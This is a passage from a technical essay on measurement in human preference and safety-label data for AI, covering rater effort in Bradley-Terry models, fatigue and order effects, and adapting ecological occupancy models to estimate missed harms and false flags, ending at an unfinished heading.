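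Other researchers treat a quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) do this in *Preference Learning with Response Time* and tested their method on preferences between images. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that some raters are faster than others, so they compare times only within groups such as one rater's choices. With simulated response times, their method matched a standard Bradley-Terry model using 61–83% as much data. Their test on language data used agreement between raters instead of response times.

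A two-second choice could mean a clear preference or a careless click. Conditions the developer sets, such as an item's position in the session or the version of the instructions, are easier to interpret than the time a rater chooses to spend.

### How effort enters a preference model

In a Bradley-Terry model, effort can't simply be another term in the score. If a rater's effort e adds γe to the scores of both outputs, it cancels:

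(s(A) + γe) − (s(B) + γe) = s(A) − s(B)

Effort can instead change how sharply the rater distinguishes between the two:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(k(e) × (s(A) − s(B)))

The slope k(e) would normally rise with effort. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses a similar slope to represent a rater's ability, where zero means random choices and an infinite slope means perfect ones. With a slope of 1, a rater prefers an output with a two-point lead 88% of the time. With a slope of 0.5, the rater prefers it only 73% of the time, and a standard model would estimate its lead as one point. If raters hurried only through legal questions, the reward model would underestimate the differences in quality between legal answers.

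Doubling every slope and halving every score gives the same predictions, so the analyst has to fix the slope at 1 for the chosen standard of effort. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) describes models with negative slopes, for raters who consistently choose the worse answer. In those models, reversing the sign of every slope and every score fits the data equally well, so the analyst needs other information to decide whether higher scores mean better answers.

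One can instead assume that raters judge some items carefully and guess on the rest. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write η for the share judged carefully. The chance that a rater prefers output A to output B is then η × p + (1 − η)/2, where p is the chance when they judge carefully. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives each rater a similar quality parameter.

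Easy comparisons can show which model fits better. When the better answer leads by two points, the slope model with a slope of 0.5 and the guessing model with a careful share of 60% both predict that raters will choose it 73% of the time. When it leads by six points, the slope model predicts 95% but the guessing model predicts only 80%, because raters who guess get even obvious cases wrong half the time.

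Neither version allows low effort to change which answer the rater tends to favor. If tired raters lean toward long answers, the model needs an interaction term, such as tiredness multiplied by the difference in length between A and B. This term cancels only if the answers are equally long.

A term for which answer appears first also doesn't cancel when two answers are compared, though two studies that randomized position suggest it may matter little for people. De Langis and colleagues found no significant preference for either position. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, while an AI judge chose it more than 60% of the time.

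The share of each answer that the rater reads would be a risky covariate to add, though it looks useful. De Langis and colleagues found that raters skipped more words in the answer they rejected (about 22) than in the one they chose (16), probably because they stopped reading once they had decided. A model with this covariate would then partly explain the choice by one of its consequences.

### Evidence on fatigue, order and layout

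Lambert lists the effects of repetitive labeling and interface design on preference data as open questions. The most detailed timing evidence comes from a different task, sentiment labeling. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The students also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row, a possible sign that they were paying less attention.

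The students sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine. The time between their labels for the same tweet predicted how well they agreed, but their speed did not. Agreement was 0.98 for tweets that all three labeled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labeled more than a day apart. The later batches had longer gaps and overlapped with a busy part of the academic year, so the study can't fully separate the effects of timing and fatigue.

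The start of a session may be unusual too. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that labeling times fell over roughly the first 25 tweets. For preference labels, *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality declined over long sessions, but it had only five raters per method.

A rater's standards can also drift over months. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) had one rater score some images again after six months. The two sets of scores agreed moderately, and the rater seemed to have become more critical.

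What a rater has just seen may affect the next rating. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one rater reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. Layout effects have stronger evidence than this single report. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators labeled 40.0% of tweets offensive when the questions about offensive language and hate speech shared a screen, compared with 33.8% under one ordering of the questions. An analyst comparing datasets with different layouts could mistake this gap for a difference in the tweets.

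### The rater state hypothesis

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained emotional strain, for example from reading distressing material, changes what raters prefer. They suggest that strained raters favor answers that immediately validate the user's feelings and leave advice for later.

If a fraction f of ratings come from strained raters, and strain changes the chance of choosing an answer by δ, the overall chance changes by f × δ. With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, which adds about 0.12 to the fitted score difference.

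Shared working conditions could also make raters less independent. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, which makes them about as informative as 48 independent raters.

The framework makes five predictions:

- Raters prefer unconditionally validating answers more as their exposure to distressing content grows.
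- Trained models show this style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions.
- Models whose raters came from different populations and worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- On prompts about distress, affected models offer more validation relative to coping strategies and other redirection.
- On borderline safety prompts, such as mentions of suicidal thoughts, affected models offer support more often and formulaic refusals less often.

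Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no data confirming these predictions. The evidence they cite on strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, not preference ranking. Only the prediction about exposure concerns raters directly, and testing it would require companies' private records. The other four concern model outputs, which could show a similar pattern if a company had deliberately made its model warm. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a pilot study on three versions of one open model, but to check their measurements, not to establish a cause.

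The hypothesis would lose support if preferences stayed stable after analysts accounted for prompt topic, model version and changes to the instructions. A stronger test would randomly vary how much distressing material raters see, with ethical review and support for the raters.

### Checking and paying raters

Developers can also try to improve effort during collection. One method is to have an expert check a sample of each rater's work, but experts and raters can reasonably disagree. Liu and colleagues calculated that for three of four real preference datasets, even an ideal test would need roughly 100 to 500 checked items per rater to reliably detect lapses in care. For someone who labels 1,000 items a week, that could mean checking about 10% to 50% of a week's work.

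They suggest secretly repeating some items. In their model, the chance that a rater gives the same answer twice is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

where η is again the share of items the rater judges carefully. Here δ measures how unstable the rater's answers are even when careful, and Liu and colleagues expect it to be small.

Real repeat judgments cast some doubt on that. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of AI answers, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in 17 of the 29 where their first preference was only slight. Putting 68% into the formula gives η(1 − δ) = 0.36. Either careless rating or unstable preferences could produce this result on its own. The formula fits this study only roughly because participants could also call a pair "about the same."

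A bonus for consistency on repeated items could also reward a shortcut, since a rater who always picks the longer answer without reading either one will be perfectly consistent. Liu and colleagues compare an all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises steadily with the measured score. In their theoretical model, steadily rising pay approaches the ideal result faster as the company checks more items, but they don't test either contract on working raters.

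Many projects instead screen for low effort. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), which collected harm ratings of AI-generated images, looked for failed attention checks, total times under 20 minutes and many items finished in less than 10–15 seconds. It also flagged people who chose "not harmful" more than 35 times. This last check can catch people who are just clicking through, but it could also catch people who sincerely find fewer images harmful, and removing them would raise the measured rate of harm. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing unusually fast ratings and avoiding pay structures that penalize careful thought.

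### When experts get the hardest items

Effort adjustment can fail badly when developers assign raters according to the content. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) studies this practice for medical texts, using predicted difficulty to decide who should label each text. This uses experts' time sensibly, but it makes their effect on the labels hard to separate from the effect of the texts.

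Suppose a developer sends every difficult medical answer to doctors and every routine answer to lay raters. Doctors flag 30% of theirs and lay raters flag 10%. Doctors may notice more harm, the medical answers may contain more of it, or both. Because expertise and difficulty always change together, the analyst can estimate only their combined effect. An analyst who includes expertise in the model but leaves out difficulty will attribute the whole gap to expertise. When the analyst sets expertise to one standard level, the predicted flag rate will be the same for both kinds of answer, even if one kind is less safe.

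*Estimating Animal Utilization Distributions from Multiple Data Types* (Watson, Joy and colleagues, 2019) explains that analysts of wildlife sightings can estimate the separate effects of effort and habitat when the two are correlated, though less precisely, but not when one is an exact linear function of the other. An unrecorded effort variable can also distort the estimated effect of habitat. In the paper's example, observers search for marine animals mostly near the shore, where chlorophyll levels are also high. If the model omits distance from the shore, the extra sightings there may look like evidence that the animals prefer water rich in chlorophyll.

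Adding a measure of difficulty helps only if the measure is good. Agreement between raters is a weak substitute, since the 2019 study found that its correlation with difficulty was only about 0.3.

Assigning some items at random fixes this. Suppose the developer gives a random sample of both kinds of answer to both groups and finds the following.

| | Flagged by lay raters | Flagged by doctors |
|---|---|---|
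| Routine answers | 10% | 21% |
| Difficult medical answers | 15% | 30% |

Doctors flag more of both kinds of answer, and both groups flag more of the medical answers. If doctors are the standard, the flag rates for the two kinds of answer differ by nine percentage points, compared with 20 in the original data. The sample must be large enough to show this difference, since with 100 answers in each cell, a 15% flag rate has a margin of error of about seven points either way. The developer would also have to limit random assignment to people who are willing and able to judge the material.

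Randomizing the order of items protects comparisons in a similar way. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stock phrase in research papers, had two people label whether examples were annoying. One annotator labeled 5.6% of the examples from recent papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labeled on a different day. Because the items came in random order, this drift affected all groups of papers alike, so it could distort the overall rate but was much less likely to distort the differences between groups.

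### How accurate the effort record must be

A developer may know only roughly how much effort raters put in. Watson and colleagues tested rough corrections for observer effort by simulating an animal that lived around the center of a square while observers concentrated in the north. They estimated effort by adding up the area observers could see over time, ignoring overlap, and ran each setting 100 times.

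This crude correction usually predicted the animal's range better than no correction. It still helped when the researchers assumed that observers could see only one-fifth as far as they really could, or five times as far. In another simulation, accounting for overlap removed the remaining bias in the estimated center of the range, but it made the predictions more variable, so their overall error did not improve.

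The crude correction did worse than no correction when there were twenty moving observers who were only weakly concentrated in the north. Together they covered most of the area, so there was little bias to remove, and the correction introduced errors of its own. Nobody appears to have repeated this test with human feedback. The same problem could arise when raters already spread their effort evenly across topics. A developer could use randomly assigned items to check whether an adjustment helps.

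## Estimating how many harmful outputs raters miss

Adjusting for effort can predict how many outputs raters would flag if they all took equal care, but not how many harmful outputs they would still miss, because a flag rate depends on both how common harmful outputs are and how often raters notice them. Occupancy models estimate these two separately from repeated observations, such as several raters' judgments of the same outputs. If the raters mostly flag the same outputs, they probably miss few harmful ones, but if most flagged outputs have only one flag, they probably miss many.

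Ecologists have used these models for more than twenty years, but applying them to human safety labels is still a proposal. The feedback numbers in the examples here are invented.

### The probability of each flag history

*Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (MacKenzie, Nichols and colleagues, 2002) sets out the standard model for surveys that visit each site several times in one season. When this model is applied to human feedback, ψ is the probability that an output is harmful, and the detection probability p is the probability that one rater flags a harmful output.

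Suppose three raters judge an output and only the second flags it. The model allows no false flags, so the output must be harmful, and the probability of this history is

P(010) = ψ × (1 − p) × p × (1 − p)

If nobody flags an output, either all three raters overlooked a harm or there was no harm to find:

P(000) = ψ(1 − p)³ + (1 − ψ)

Multiplying these probabilities across all the outputs gives the likelihood. If n₀ outputs have no flags, and n₁, n₂ and n₃ outputs have one, two and three flags, the likelihood is

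L(ψ, p) = [ψ(1 − p)³ + 1 − ψ]^n₀ × [ψp(1 − p)²]^n₁ × [ψp²(1 − p)]^n₂ × [ψp³]^n₃

The estimates are the values of ψ and p that maximize L. This simple version requires repeat ratings because, with one rater per output, the flag rate determines only the product ψp, which leaves the same ambiguity as thumbs-down clicks.

Covariates enter through two equations, one for harm and one for detection:

log-odds that an output is harmful = a₀ + a₁ × topic + a₂ × length

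log-odds that a rater flags a harmful output = b₀ + b₁ × reading time + b₂ × length

Variables in the harm equation must have the same value for every rater who sees an output. Rater effort belongs in the detection equation, where variables can differ from one rating to the next. Length can appear in both, since long answers may contain more harm and also make it harder to spot. If a rater skips an output, the analyst leaves that rating's factor out of the likelihood. In simulations by MacKenzie and colleagues, losing 20% of visits at random increased the standard error of ψ by about 11%.

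Safety raters sometimes flag harmless outputs, and these false detections can push the estimate of ψ too high. In *Occupancy models in R*, Nicvert (2026) warns of this effect for false detections in general.

### A worked example

A developer has 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are harmful (ψ = 0.2). Three raters judge every output, and each rater has a 50% chance of flagging a harmful one (p = 0.5). The chance that all three miss a harmful output is 0.5³, or 12.5%, so the developer should expect 25 harmful outputs with no flags and 175 with at least one. Of those 175, 75 should have one flag, 75 two and 25 three.

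The developer sees only those counts and the 825 outputs without flags. For three raters, the most likely value of p satisfies

average number of flags per flagged output = 3p / (1 − (1 − p)³)

The 175 flagged outputs have 300 flags, an average of about 1.71 per output, and p = 0.5 solves the equation. Raters with that detection probability flag 87.5% of harmful outputs at least once, so the estimated total is 175 / 0.875 = 200, and ψ is 0.2. The usual 95% margin of error for ψ would be about three percentage points.

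The model can't identify the 25 missed outputs, but it gives the chance that any unflagged output is harmful, which is 25/825, or about 3%. A developer could use that figure to decide whether a second review is worth the money.

Ecologists find similar detection rates in the field. *Accounting for Imperfect Detection in Ecology* reviewed published studies that estimated the probability of detection in a single survey. The median of the studies' lowest estimates was 0.29, and the median of their highest was 0.71. The researchers in these studies had chosen to estimate detection, presumably because they expected problems with it.

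MacKenzie and colleagues tried the model on volunteer records of frogs and toads calling at wetlands in Maryland. Volunteers heard American toads at 10 of 29 sites, or 34%, and the model estimated that toads occupied 49%. The standard error was about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 23% to 75%. The correction hardly mattered for spring peepers, small frogs that volunteers heard at 83% of sites and that the model estimated occupied 85%.

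Nicvert's simulated example is a cleaner demonstration than the wetlands one because the true number of occupied sites is known. The species occupied 73 of 100 sites, simulated visitors detected it at 51, and the model estimated that 74% were occupied. But Nicvert generated the data from the same model that produced the estimate, and real data can violate that model's assumptions.

### When some harms are harder to notice

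In the simple model, every harmful output has the same detection probability. Suppose instead that 100 of the 200 harmful outputs are obvious (p = 0.9) and 100 are subtle (p = 0.1). The average probability is still 0.5, but raters now flag only 127 outputs, and nearly all of the 73 they miss are subtle.

These 127 outputs also have 300 flags, but the average is now 2.36 per flagged output because almost every rater flags the obvious harms. Under the simple model, this agreement implies that raters rarely miss anything. The model estimates p at about 0.78 and the number of harmful outputs at about 128, only one more than the raters flagged.

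A careful analyst would notice that the counts don't fit a constant p of 0.78, which would give about 15 outputs with one flag, 52 with two and 61 with three. The actual counts are 27, 27 and 73. The analyst could then let p vary, but the data don't determine how it varies, since the last two rows of this table have identical counts.

| Harmful outputs | No flags | One flag | Two flags | Three flags |
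|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, all with p = 0.5 | 825 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| 100 with p = 0.9 and 100 with p = 0.1 | 873 | 27 | 27 | 73 |
| 64 with p = 1 and 72 with p = 0.5 | 873 | 27 | 27 | 73 |

A total of 200 harmful outputs, with 73 missed, fits the counts exactly as well as a total of 136, with nine missed. Collecting more outputs with three ratings each would not distinguish the two cases, so the analyst cannot identify the total without assuming something about how p varies.

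In *Site Occupancy Models with Heterogeneous Detection Probabilities*, Royle (2006) found the same problem in real bird surveys with 50 stops and 11 visits to each. Observers recorded tree swallows at 58% of the stops. The constant-p model estimated occupancy at 59% but fitted badly. Three models that let p vary in different ways fitted about equally well but estimated occupancy at 67%, 78% and 92%. Blue jay detection showed no sign of varying, and most of the models gave similar estimates.

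Royle's calculations suggest that the choice of model matters most when many sites have a detection probability near zero. Raising the average detection probability shrank the differences between the models' estimates, while adding visits usually didn't resolve them. For feedback, this is a reason to give raters better instructions and tools rather than hire more raters. Recording what makes a harm hard to spot, such as technical content, would also help, because the model could use it as a covariate to explain some of the variation in detection.

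Software testers have used models that allow for this variation. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) uses capture-recapture to estimate how many bugs remain after crowdworkers have tested a program. It allows separately for some bugs being harder to find and some workers finding more. In its illustrative example, six samples of reports contain 12 different bugs, seven of which appear only once, and the estimated total is 24. Bug reports are more like safety labels than bird counts are, but this method also has to assume a particular form of variation.

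Differences between raters bias the estimate less than differences between harms, if the developer assigns raters at random. Suppose half the raters catch 90% of harms and half catch 10%. If three raters drawn at random from the whole pool check each output, each rating has a 50% chance of catching a harm, and the simple model correctly estimates 200 harmful outputs. If each team of three instead contains only careful raters or only careless ones, the numbers of harmful outputs flagged by one, two and three raters are again 27, 27 and 73, and the estimate falls to 128. With rater identifiers, the analyst could at least estimate a separate detection probability, p, for each team.

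The detection probability, p, may also be unusual for the outputs that matter most. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which uses language models as labelers, gives more weight to content that more people see. If labelers make more mistakes on widely seen content, error rates measured on a convenient test set will give the wrong correction. The same would apply to human raters if a developer wanted to know how often users encounter harm.

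### Raters who make the same mistakes

The model also assumes that raters judge independently, so when one rater flags a harmful output, other raters are no more likely to flag it. Raters who can see each other's labels break this assumption, and raters who learned from the same misleading example may break it too.

In the original example, suppose the third rater copies the second. Raters would flag 150 of the 200 harmful outputs, and the model would estimate a total of about 158 because it treats the copied flags as independent. Hiding other raters' labels prevents direct copying, but it doesn't help if all the raters have the same gap in their knowledge.

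The closest test on AI data used logs rather than human judgments. Theodoro estimated the number of actions AI agents took from several incomplete logs, much as an occupancy model uses several raters. In tests on a live system, Theodoro repeatedly shut down and restarted the logging components, and the 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs (97%). Another 23 planned runs failed integrity checks, and counting them all as misses would lower the rate to 90%.

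The method did much worse in simulations with shared or selective losses. When the logs lost 12 consecutive actions at a time, the interval contained the true value only 56% of the time. When losses were a fifth higher for actions that one of the records couldn't show, this fell to 19%, and nothing in the results showed that the method had failed.

The method's success depended heavily on the type of record used. With only two similar logs, the interval contained the true value in just 10 of the 277 live runs. The successful version also used a record of the system's final state, which showed what the agents had changed. By analogy, a developer might learn more from adding a rater who runs the code or looks up the cited sources than from adding a third who only reads the answer.

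### Closure and the wood thrush

Closure means the true state of a site doesn't change between observations. This is easier to achieve with a saved output than with a bird, since the text stays the same. But an output can change from acceptable to harmful if the developer revises the definition of harm between ratings, or if new medical evidence shows that its advice is dangerous.

*Occupancy estimation and the closure assumption* (2009) pointed out that ecologists had done little to find out how often real sites violate closure. In *Thinking beyond the closure assumption* (2024), Valente, Jirinec and Leu tracked 41 male wood thrushes to examine this problem. The birds moved around within their territories and occasionally shifted territory, so a survey point could be occupied in the morning and empty in the afternoon. The team simulated populations that moved in the same way, then surveyed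 them under 162 protocols with different survey lengths, gaps between surveys, numbers of surveys and search areas.

Average occupancy estimates ranged from 18% to 80% depending on the protocol. Short surveys close together gave good estimates of the share of sites with a thrush at a given moment. Longer surveys with longer gaps between them gave good estimates of the share a thrush used during a day, but underestimated the share used over the whole season. A simple regression that ignored missed birds estimated the share at a given moment better than the occupancy model did, but not the share used over a day or a season.

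Part of this range therefore comes from the protocols measuring different things. In a follow-up, *Survey protocols drive heterogeneity in occupancy estimates that cannot be standardized*, Parvin, Jirinec and colleagues (2026) tried to convert estimates from 90 protocols to a common standard. None of their methods did so reliably, and they recommend using the same protocol throughout a monitoring program. A developer comparing harm rates between two model releases should likewise keep the number of raters, the instructions and the time between ratings the same.

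Comparing ratings made close together with ratings made weeks apart could reveal a problem with closure. If agreement falls as the gap grows, the status of the outputs may have changed, or the raters may have changed, as possibly happened in the study of Setswana tweets.

### What counts as a site

A developer has at least three options for what to treat as a site, and the meaning of ψ depends on the choice.

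| Site | What ψ describes | What has to stay constant |
|---|---|---|
| One saved output | Share of outputs that are harmful | The definition of harm and the relevant facts |
| One prompt, with a new answer for each rater | Share of prompts that can lead to a harmful answer | The model, its settings and how often each prompt leads to harm |
| A cluster of similar outputs | Share of clusters that contain harm | The mix of outputs that raters see from each cluster |

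Suppose a chatbot has a 10% chance of answering any given prompt harmfully, and each rater sees a newly generated answer. If raters flag half of the harmful answers (p = 0.5), they flag 5% of all answers. The occupancy model would fit these data best with ψ near 1 and a detection probability near 0.05. This describes the prompts reasonably well, since all of them can lead to harm, but a developer who read ψ as the share of harmful answers would overestimate that share about tenfold.

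A saved output is the clearest choice of site, but few outputs get several ratings outside a planned study. Using clusters of outputs as sites would let developers use existing data, as ecologists do when they group nearby eBird checklists. In *Spatial Clustering of Citizen Science Data Improves Downstream Species Distribution Models*, Ahmed, Roth and colleagues (2024) compared ten ways of grouping checklists for 31 bird species in southwestern Oregon. They fitted occupancy models to 2,497 checklists from 2017 and tested how well the models predicted detections on checklists from 2018.

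The best methods grouped checklists by both location and habitat. Methods that used location alone and kept every checklist ranked in the middle. The three methods that discarded records ranked last, including two based on eBird guidelines, which drop any location with only one visit. For feedback data, this suggests grouping outputs by topic and task type as well as by similar wording, and keeping outputs that don't resemble any others.

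Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that their test could check only whether a model predicted what birders reported, which is the product of occupancy and detection. A model can predict that product well and still get both occupancy and detection wrong. Treating each checklist as its own site scored almost as well as the best practical method, even though other researchers doubt that single visits can separate the two quantities. For most species, maps of estimated occupancy also differed visibly depending on how the team had built the sites.

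Clusters of outputs would be even harder to validate. Two answers about the same drug can be worded almost identically but give different doses, and a text embedding might place them close together.

### Whether the correction is worth making

Ecologists disagree about how much occupancy models improve on counting the sites where someone saw the species. Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2013), in *Fitting and Interpreting Occupancy Models*, argue that ignoring missed detections can be better than correcting for them. They fitted the model to two species of thornbill, a small Australian bird, in woodland patches that observers visited twice per survey. For the rarer species, estimated occupancy varied between zero and one from survey to survey.

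Welsh and colleagues mainly argue that birds are easier to detect where there are more of them, so p varies between sites in a way that nobody can observe directly. In their simulations with this kind of variation, the occupancy model was about as biased as an analysis that ignored missed birds, and its estimates often varied more.

Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2014) replied with their own simulations in *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*. In one, a species occupied 40% of sites and was fairly easy to detect. In another, it occupied 80% and was hard to detect. With two visits, observers would detect it at about 30% of sites in both cases. An analyst who ignored missed detections would therefore report about 30% either way, and couldn't tell whether that was slightly too low or less than half the true figure.

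The reply concedes that the simple count can be more accurate in small samples. In the easier case, with 55 sites and two visits each, the occupancy model's typical error was about 22 percentage points, compared with 13 for the simple count. With 165 sites, both errors were about 10 points. Adding more sites continues to improve the occupancy model's estimate, while the simple count only becomes more precise around the wrong value.

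Guillera-Arroita and colleagues also reran the simulation in which detection varied with abundance. They point out that it was extreme, since the species was almost undetectable at some occupied sites and hard to miss at others. Even so, the occupancy model did slightly better, with a typical error of 17 points compared with 18, and it did clearly better when the variation was less extreme.

In their rejoinder, *Adjusting for One Issue while Ignoring Others Can Make Things Worse*, Welsh, Lindenmayer and Donnelly (2015) accept that the model works when its assumptions hold. But they argue that an analyst can't tell from the data whether the assumptions hold, and so can't tell whether the correction has helped.

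Later work on bird counts gives both sides some support. In *Comparing N-mixture models and GLMMs for relative abundance estimation*, Goldstein and de Valpine (2022) fitted two kinds of model to 396 sets of eBird counts, one that estimates detection separately, as an occupancy model does, and one that doesn't. The models with separate detection fitted clearly better in 50% of the datasets and clearly worse in 26%. In some datasets, however, the separate estimates of how many birds were present and what share of them observers detected were unstable, though their product was nearly always stable.

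For safety labels, the dispute is about how many harms raters almost always miss. The correction can recover most of the missed harms if few are that hard to notice, but it may do almost nothing if many are. In one case, it raised the count from 127 to 128 when the true number was 200. The greater danger in such cases is that a developer reports 128 as the corrected figure and stops looking for more harms.

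The rejoinder is right that the original ratings can't settle this, but new evidence can. In the two cases with identical counts, either nine or 73 of the 873 unflagged outputs were harmful. If specialists rechecked a random sample of 200 unflagged outputs, they would find, on average, about two harmful ones in the first case and 17 in the second, provided they could recognize the subtle harms.

### What repeat rating costs

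Three ratings per output cost about three times as much as one and expose raters to three times as much harmful material. With a fixed budget, each extra rating of one output leaves one fewer for the others. The table shows the 95% margin of error for ψ if a developer can afford 3,000 ratings, 20% of outputs are harmful and all the model's assumptions hold.

| Raters per output | Outputs | Margin if p = 0.5 | Margin if p = 0.2 |
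|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,500 | ±3.0 points | ±9.3 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | ±2.8 points | ±6.6 points |
| 6 | 500 | ±3.5 points | ±4.9 points |
| 10 | 300 | ±4.5 points | ±5.0 points |

When each rater notices half of all harms (p = 0.5), three or four raters per output is about right. When each notices only a fifth (p = 0.2), the developer should use more raters on fewer outputs, roughly nine to thirteen on each. These numbers give an 85–95% chance that at least one rater notices a harm, which matches the chance of detecting a species where it is present in what Guillera-Arroita and colleagues report are usually the best survey designs. MacKenzie and colleagues warn that if p is below about 0.15 and there are fewer than seven visits, an estimate of ψ close to 1 may only mean that the model can't separate absence from missed detection.

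They also suggest a design that needs fewer visits, in which surveyors revisit only some sites and apply the detection probability estimated there to the rest. A developer with 10,000 outputs could get three ratings for a random 1,000 and one for each of the others, which would take 12,000 ratings instead of the 30,000 needed to rate every output three times. The single ratings would need to come from the same pool of raters as the repeated ones, under the same instructions. Altwegg and Nichols (2019), in *Occupancy models for citizen-science data*, recommend planning a survey and its analysis together in this way, although extensions of the basic model can deal with some problems afterwards.

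Extra ratings can't reveal a harm that none of the raters can recognize. Suppose an answer contains a security flaw that only a specialist would spot, and all the raters are lay people. Then p = 0, and the probability of a history with no flags is ψ(1 − 0)³ + (1 − ψ) = 1 for any ψ. A thousand lay raters would no more flag the answer than three would, and the model would count it as harmless.

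## Separating false alarms from real disagreement

The basic occupancy model assumes that every flag is correct. But when harms are rare, even careful raters can put more flags on harmless outputs than on harmful ones.

### Why false flags matter most when harms are rare

Suppose a developer has 100,000 outputs, of which 1,000 (1%) are harmful. Three raters judge every output, and each rater flags half of the harmful outputs (p = 0.5) and 1% of the harmless ones.

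| Flags | Harmful outputs | Harmless outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | 96,060 | 96,185 |
| One | 375 | 2,911 | 3,286 |
| Two | 375 | 29 | 404 |
| Three | 125 | 0 | 125 |

About 77% of the flagged outputs are harmless. An analyst who assumes there are no false flags would conclude from the many outputs flagged by only one rater that raters miss most harms. The basic model would put p at about 0.15 and estimate that 9.7% of outputs are harmful, nearly ten times the true share. Counting every flagged output gives 3.8%, so here the uncorrected count is more accurate.

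If 20% of outputs were harmful, the model's estimate with the same raters would be 23.7%. They would raise almost as many false flags as before, but far more true ones.

Adding raters gives each harmless output more chances to receive a false flag. If each rater falsely flags 1% of harmless outputs, about 3% of those outputs get at least one flag from three raters, and 9.6% get one from ten. Using ten raters to catch subtle harms therefore makes it more important to account for false flags.

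### A model with two kinds of error

Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized Site Occupancy Models Allowing for False Positive and False Negative Errors*, add one parameter to the basic model. In feedback terms, p₁₁ is the chance that a rater flags a harmful output and p₁₀ is the chance that a rater flags a harmless one. If T raters judge an output and y of them flag it, the probability of that flag history is

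ψ × p₁₁^y × (1 − p₁₁)^(T − y) + (1 − ψ) × p₁₀^y × (1 − p₁₀)^(T − y)

where ψ is again the share of outputs that are harmful. Setting p₁₀ to zero gives the basic model. Three raters provide just enough information to estimate the three unknowns, since the analyst knows the shares of outputs with one, two and three flags. Two raters don't provide enough.

Even with many raters, the equation has two solutions, because swapping p₁₁ with p₁₀ and ψ with 1 − ψ leaves every probability unchanged. In the example, 1% of outputs are harmful, and raters flag 50% of those and 1% of the rest. The data would fit equally well if 99% of outputs were harmful and raters flagged 1% of those and 50% of the rest. Royle and Link choose between the solutions by assuming that p₁₁ is larger than p₁₀. That is sensible if raters do better than chance, but we can't tell from the flags alone which group of outputs is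 harmful.

Royle and Link tried the model on bird surveys with the same design as those in Royle's study of varying detection. Allowing for false detections cut estimated occupancy for the common yellowthroat from 72% to 36%. For the song sparrow, it cut the estimate from 52% to 41%, even though the estimated false-detection rate was only 1.9%. Nobody knew which stops the birds occupied, so these results show how much the estimates depend on whether the model allows for false detections, but not which estimates were right.

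The correct answer in the simulations was 60%. With false-detection rates of 5% or 10%, the basic model's average estimates ranged from 69% to 82%. The new model's averages stayed between 56% and 60%, but individual estimates could be far off when there were few sites and the species was hard to detect.

The new model can also misclassify subtle harms as false alarms. In the earlier example with 100 obvious harms and 100 subtle ones, raters made no false flags; 873 outputs received no flags, 27 received one, 27 received two and 73 received three. Royle and Link's model fits those counts exactly with 103 harmful outputs, a detection probability of 89% and a false-flag rate of 0.9%. A developer would conclude that raters were slightly too suspicious, when they had missed 73 harms.

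### Confirming some of the flags

*Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller, Nichols and colleagues, 2011) describes this confusion as one of the problems that have limited Royle and Link's model. The paper's remedy is to include some detections that are certain to be correct. In frog surveys, for example, surveyors may be unsure of a faint call but certain of a frog they have caught. Catching can miss frogs, as long as it never records one that isn't there.

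They tested the remedy with recorded frog calls that researchers had broadcast, so they knew the true answer. The basic model overestimated occupancy by nearly 80%. The new models were highly accurate when a small portion of the true detections counted as certain. In simulations, keeping the uncertain detections also worked better than discarding them.

Applying this to safety flags is a proposal. A developer could confirm a security flaw by running the code, or a dangerous dose by checking a medical reference. In the example with subtle harms, specialists could check the 27 outputs that received a single flag. If raters never flag harmless outputs, all 27 are harmful, but if the false-alarm explanation is right, only about three are. The model also assumes that error rates are the same in the checked cases as elsewhere, so developers shouldn't check only the types of harm that are easiest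 to confirm.

When nobody can confirm the original records, ecologists can test the observers separately. In *Uncertainty in biological monitoring*, Ruiz-Gutierrez, Hooten and Grant estimate false-alarm rates from trials in which volunteers listen to recordings and name the species they hear. They applied the method to a volunteer frog survey in the northeastern United States, where ignoring false alarms biased the estimates for four of ten species and overstated the number of occupied routes by up to 70%.

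A developer could similarly mix known harmless outputs into raters' normal work. Measuring a 1% false-flag rate to within half a percentage point would take about 1,500 ratings of these outputs. The outputs would have to be as tempting to flag as the harmless ones raters normally see, or the measured rate would be too low.

### Wolves that were not there

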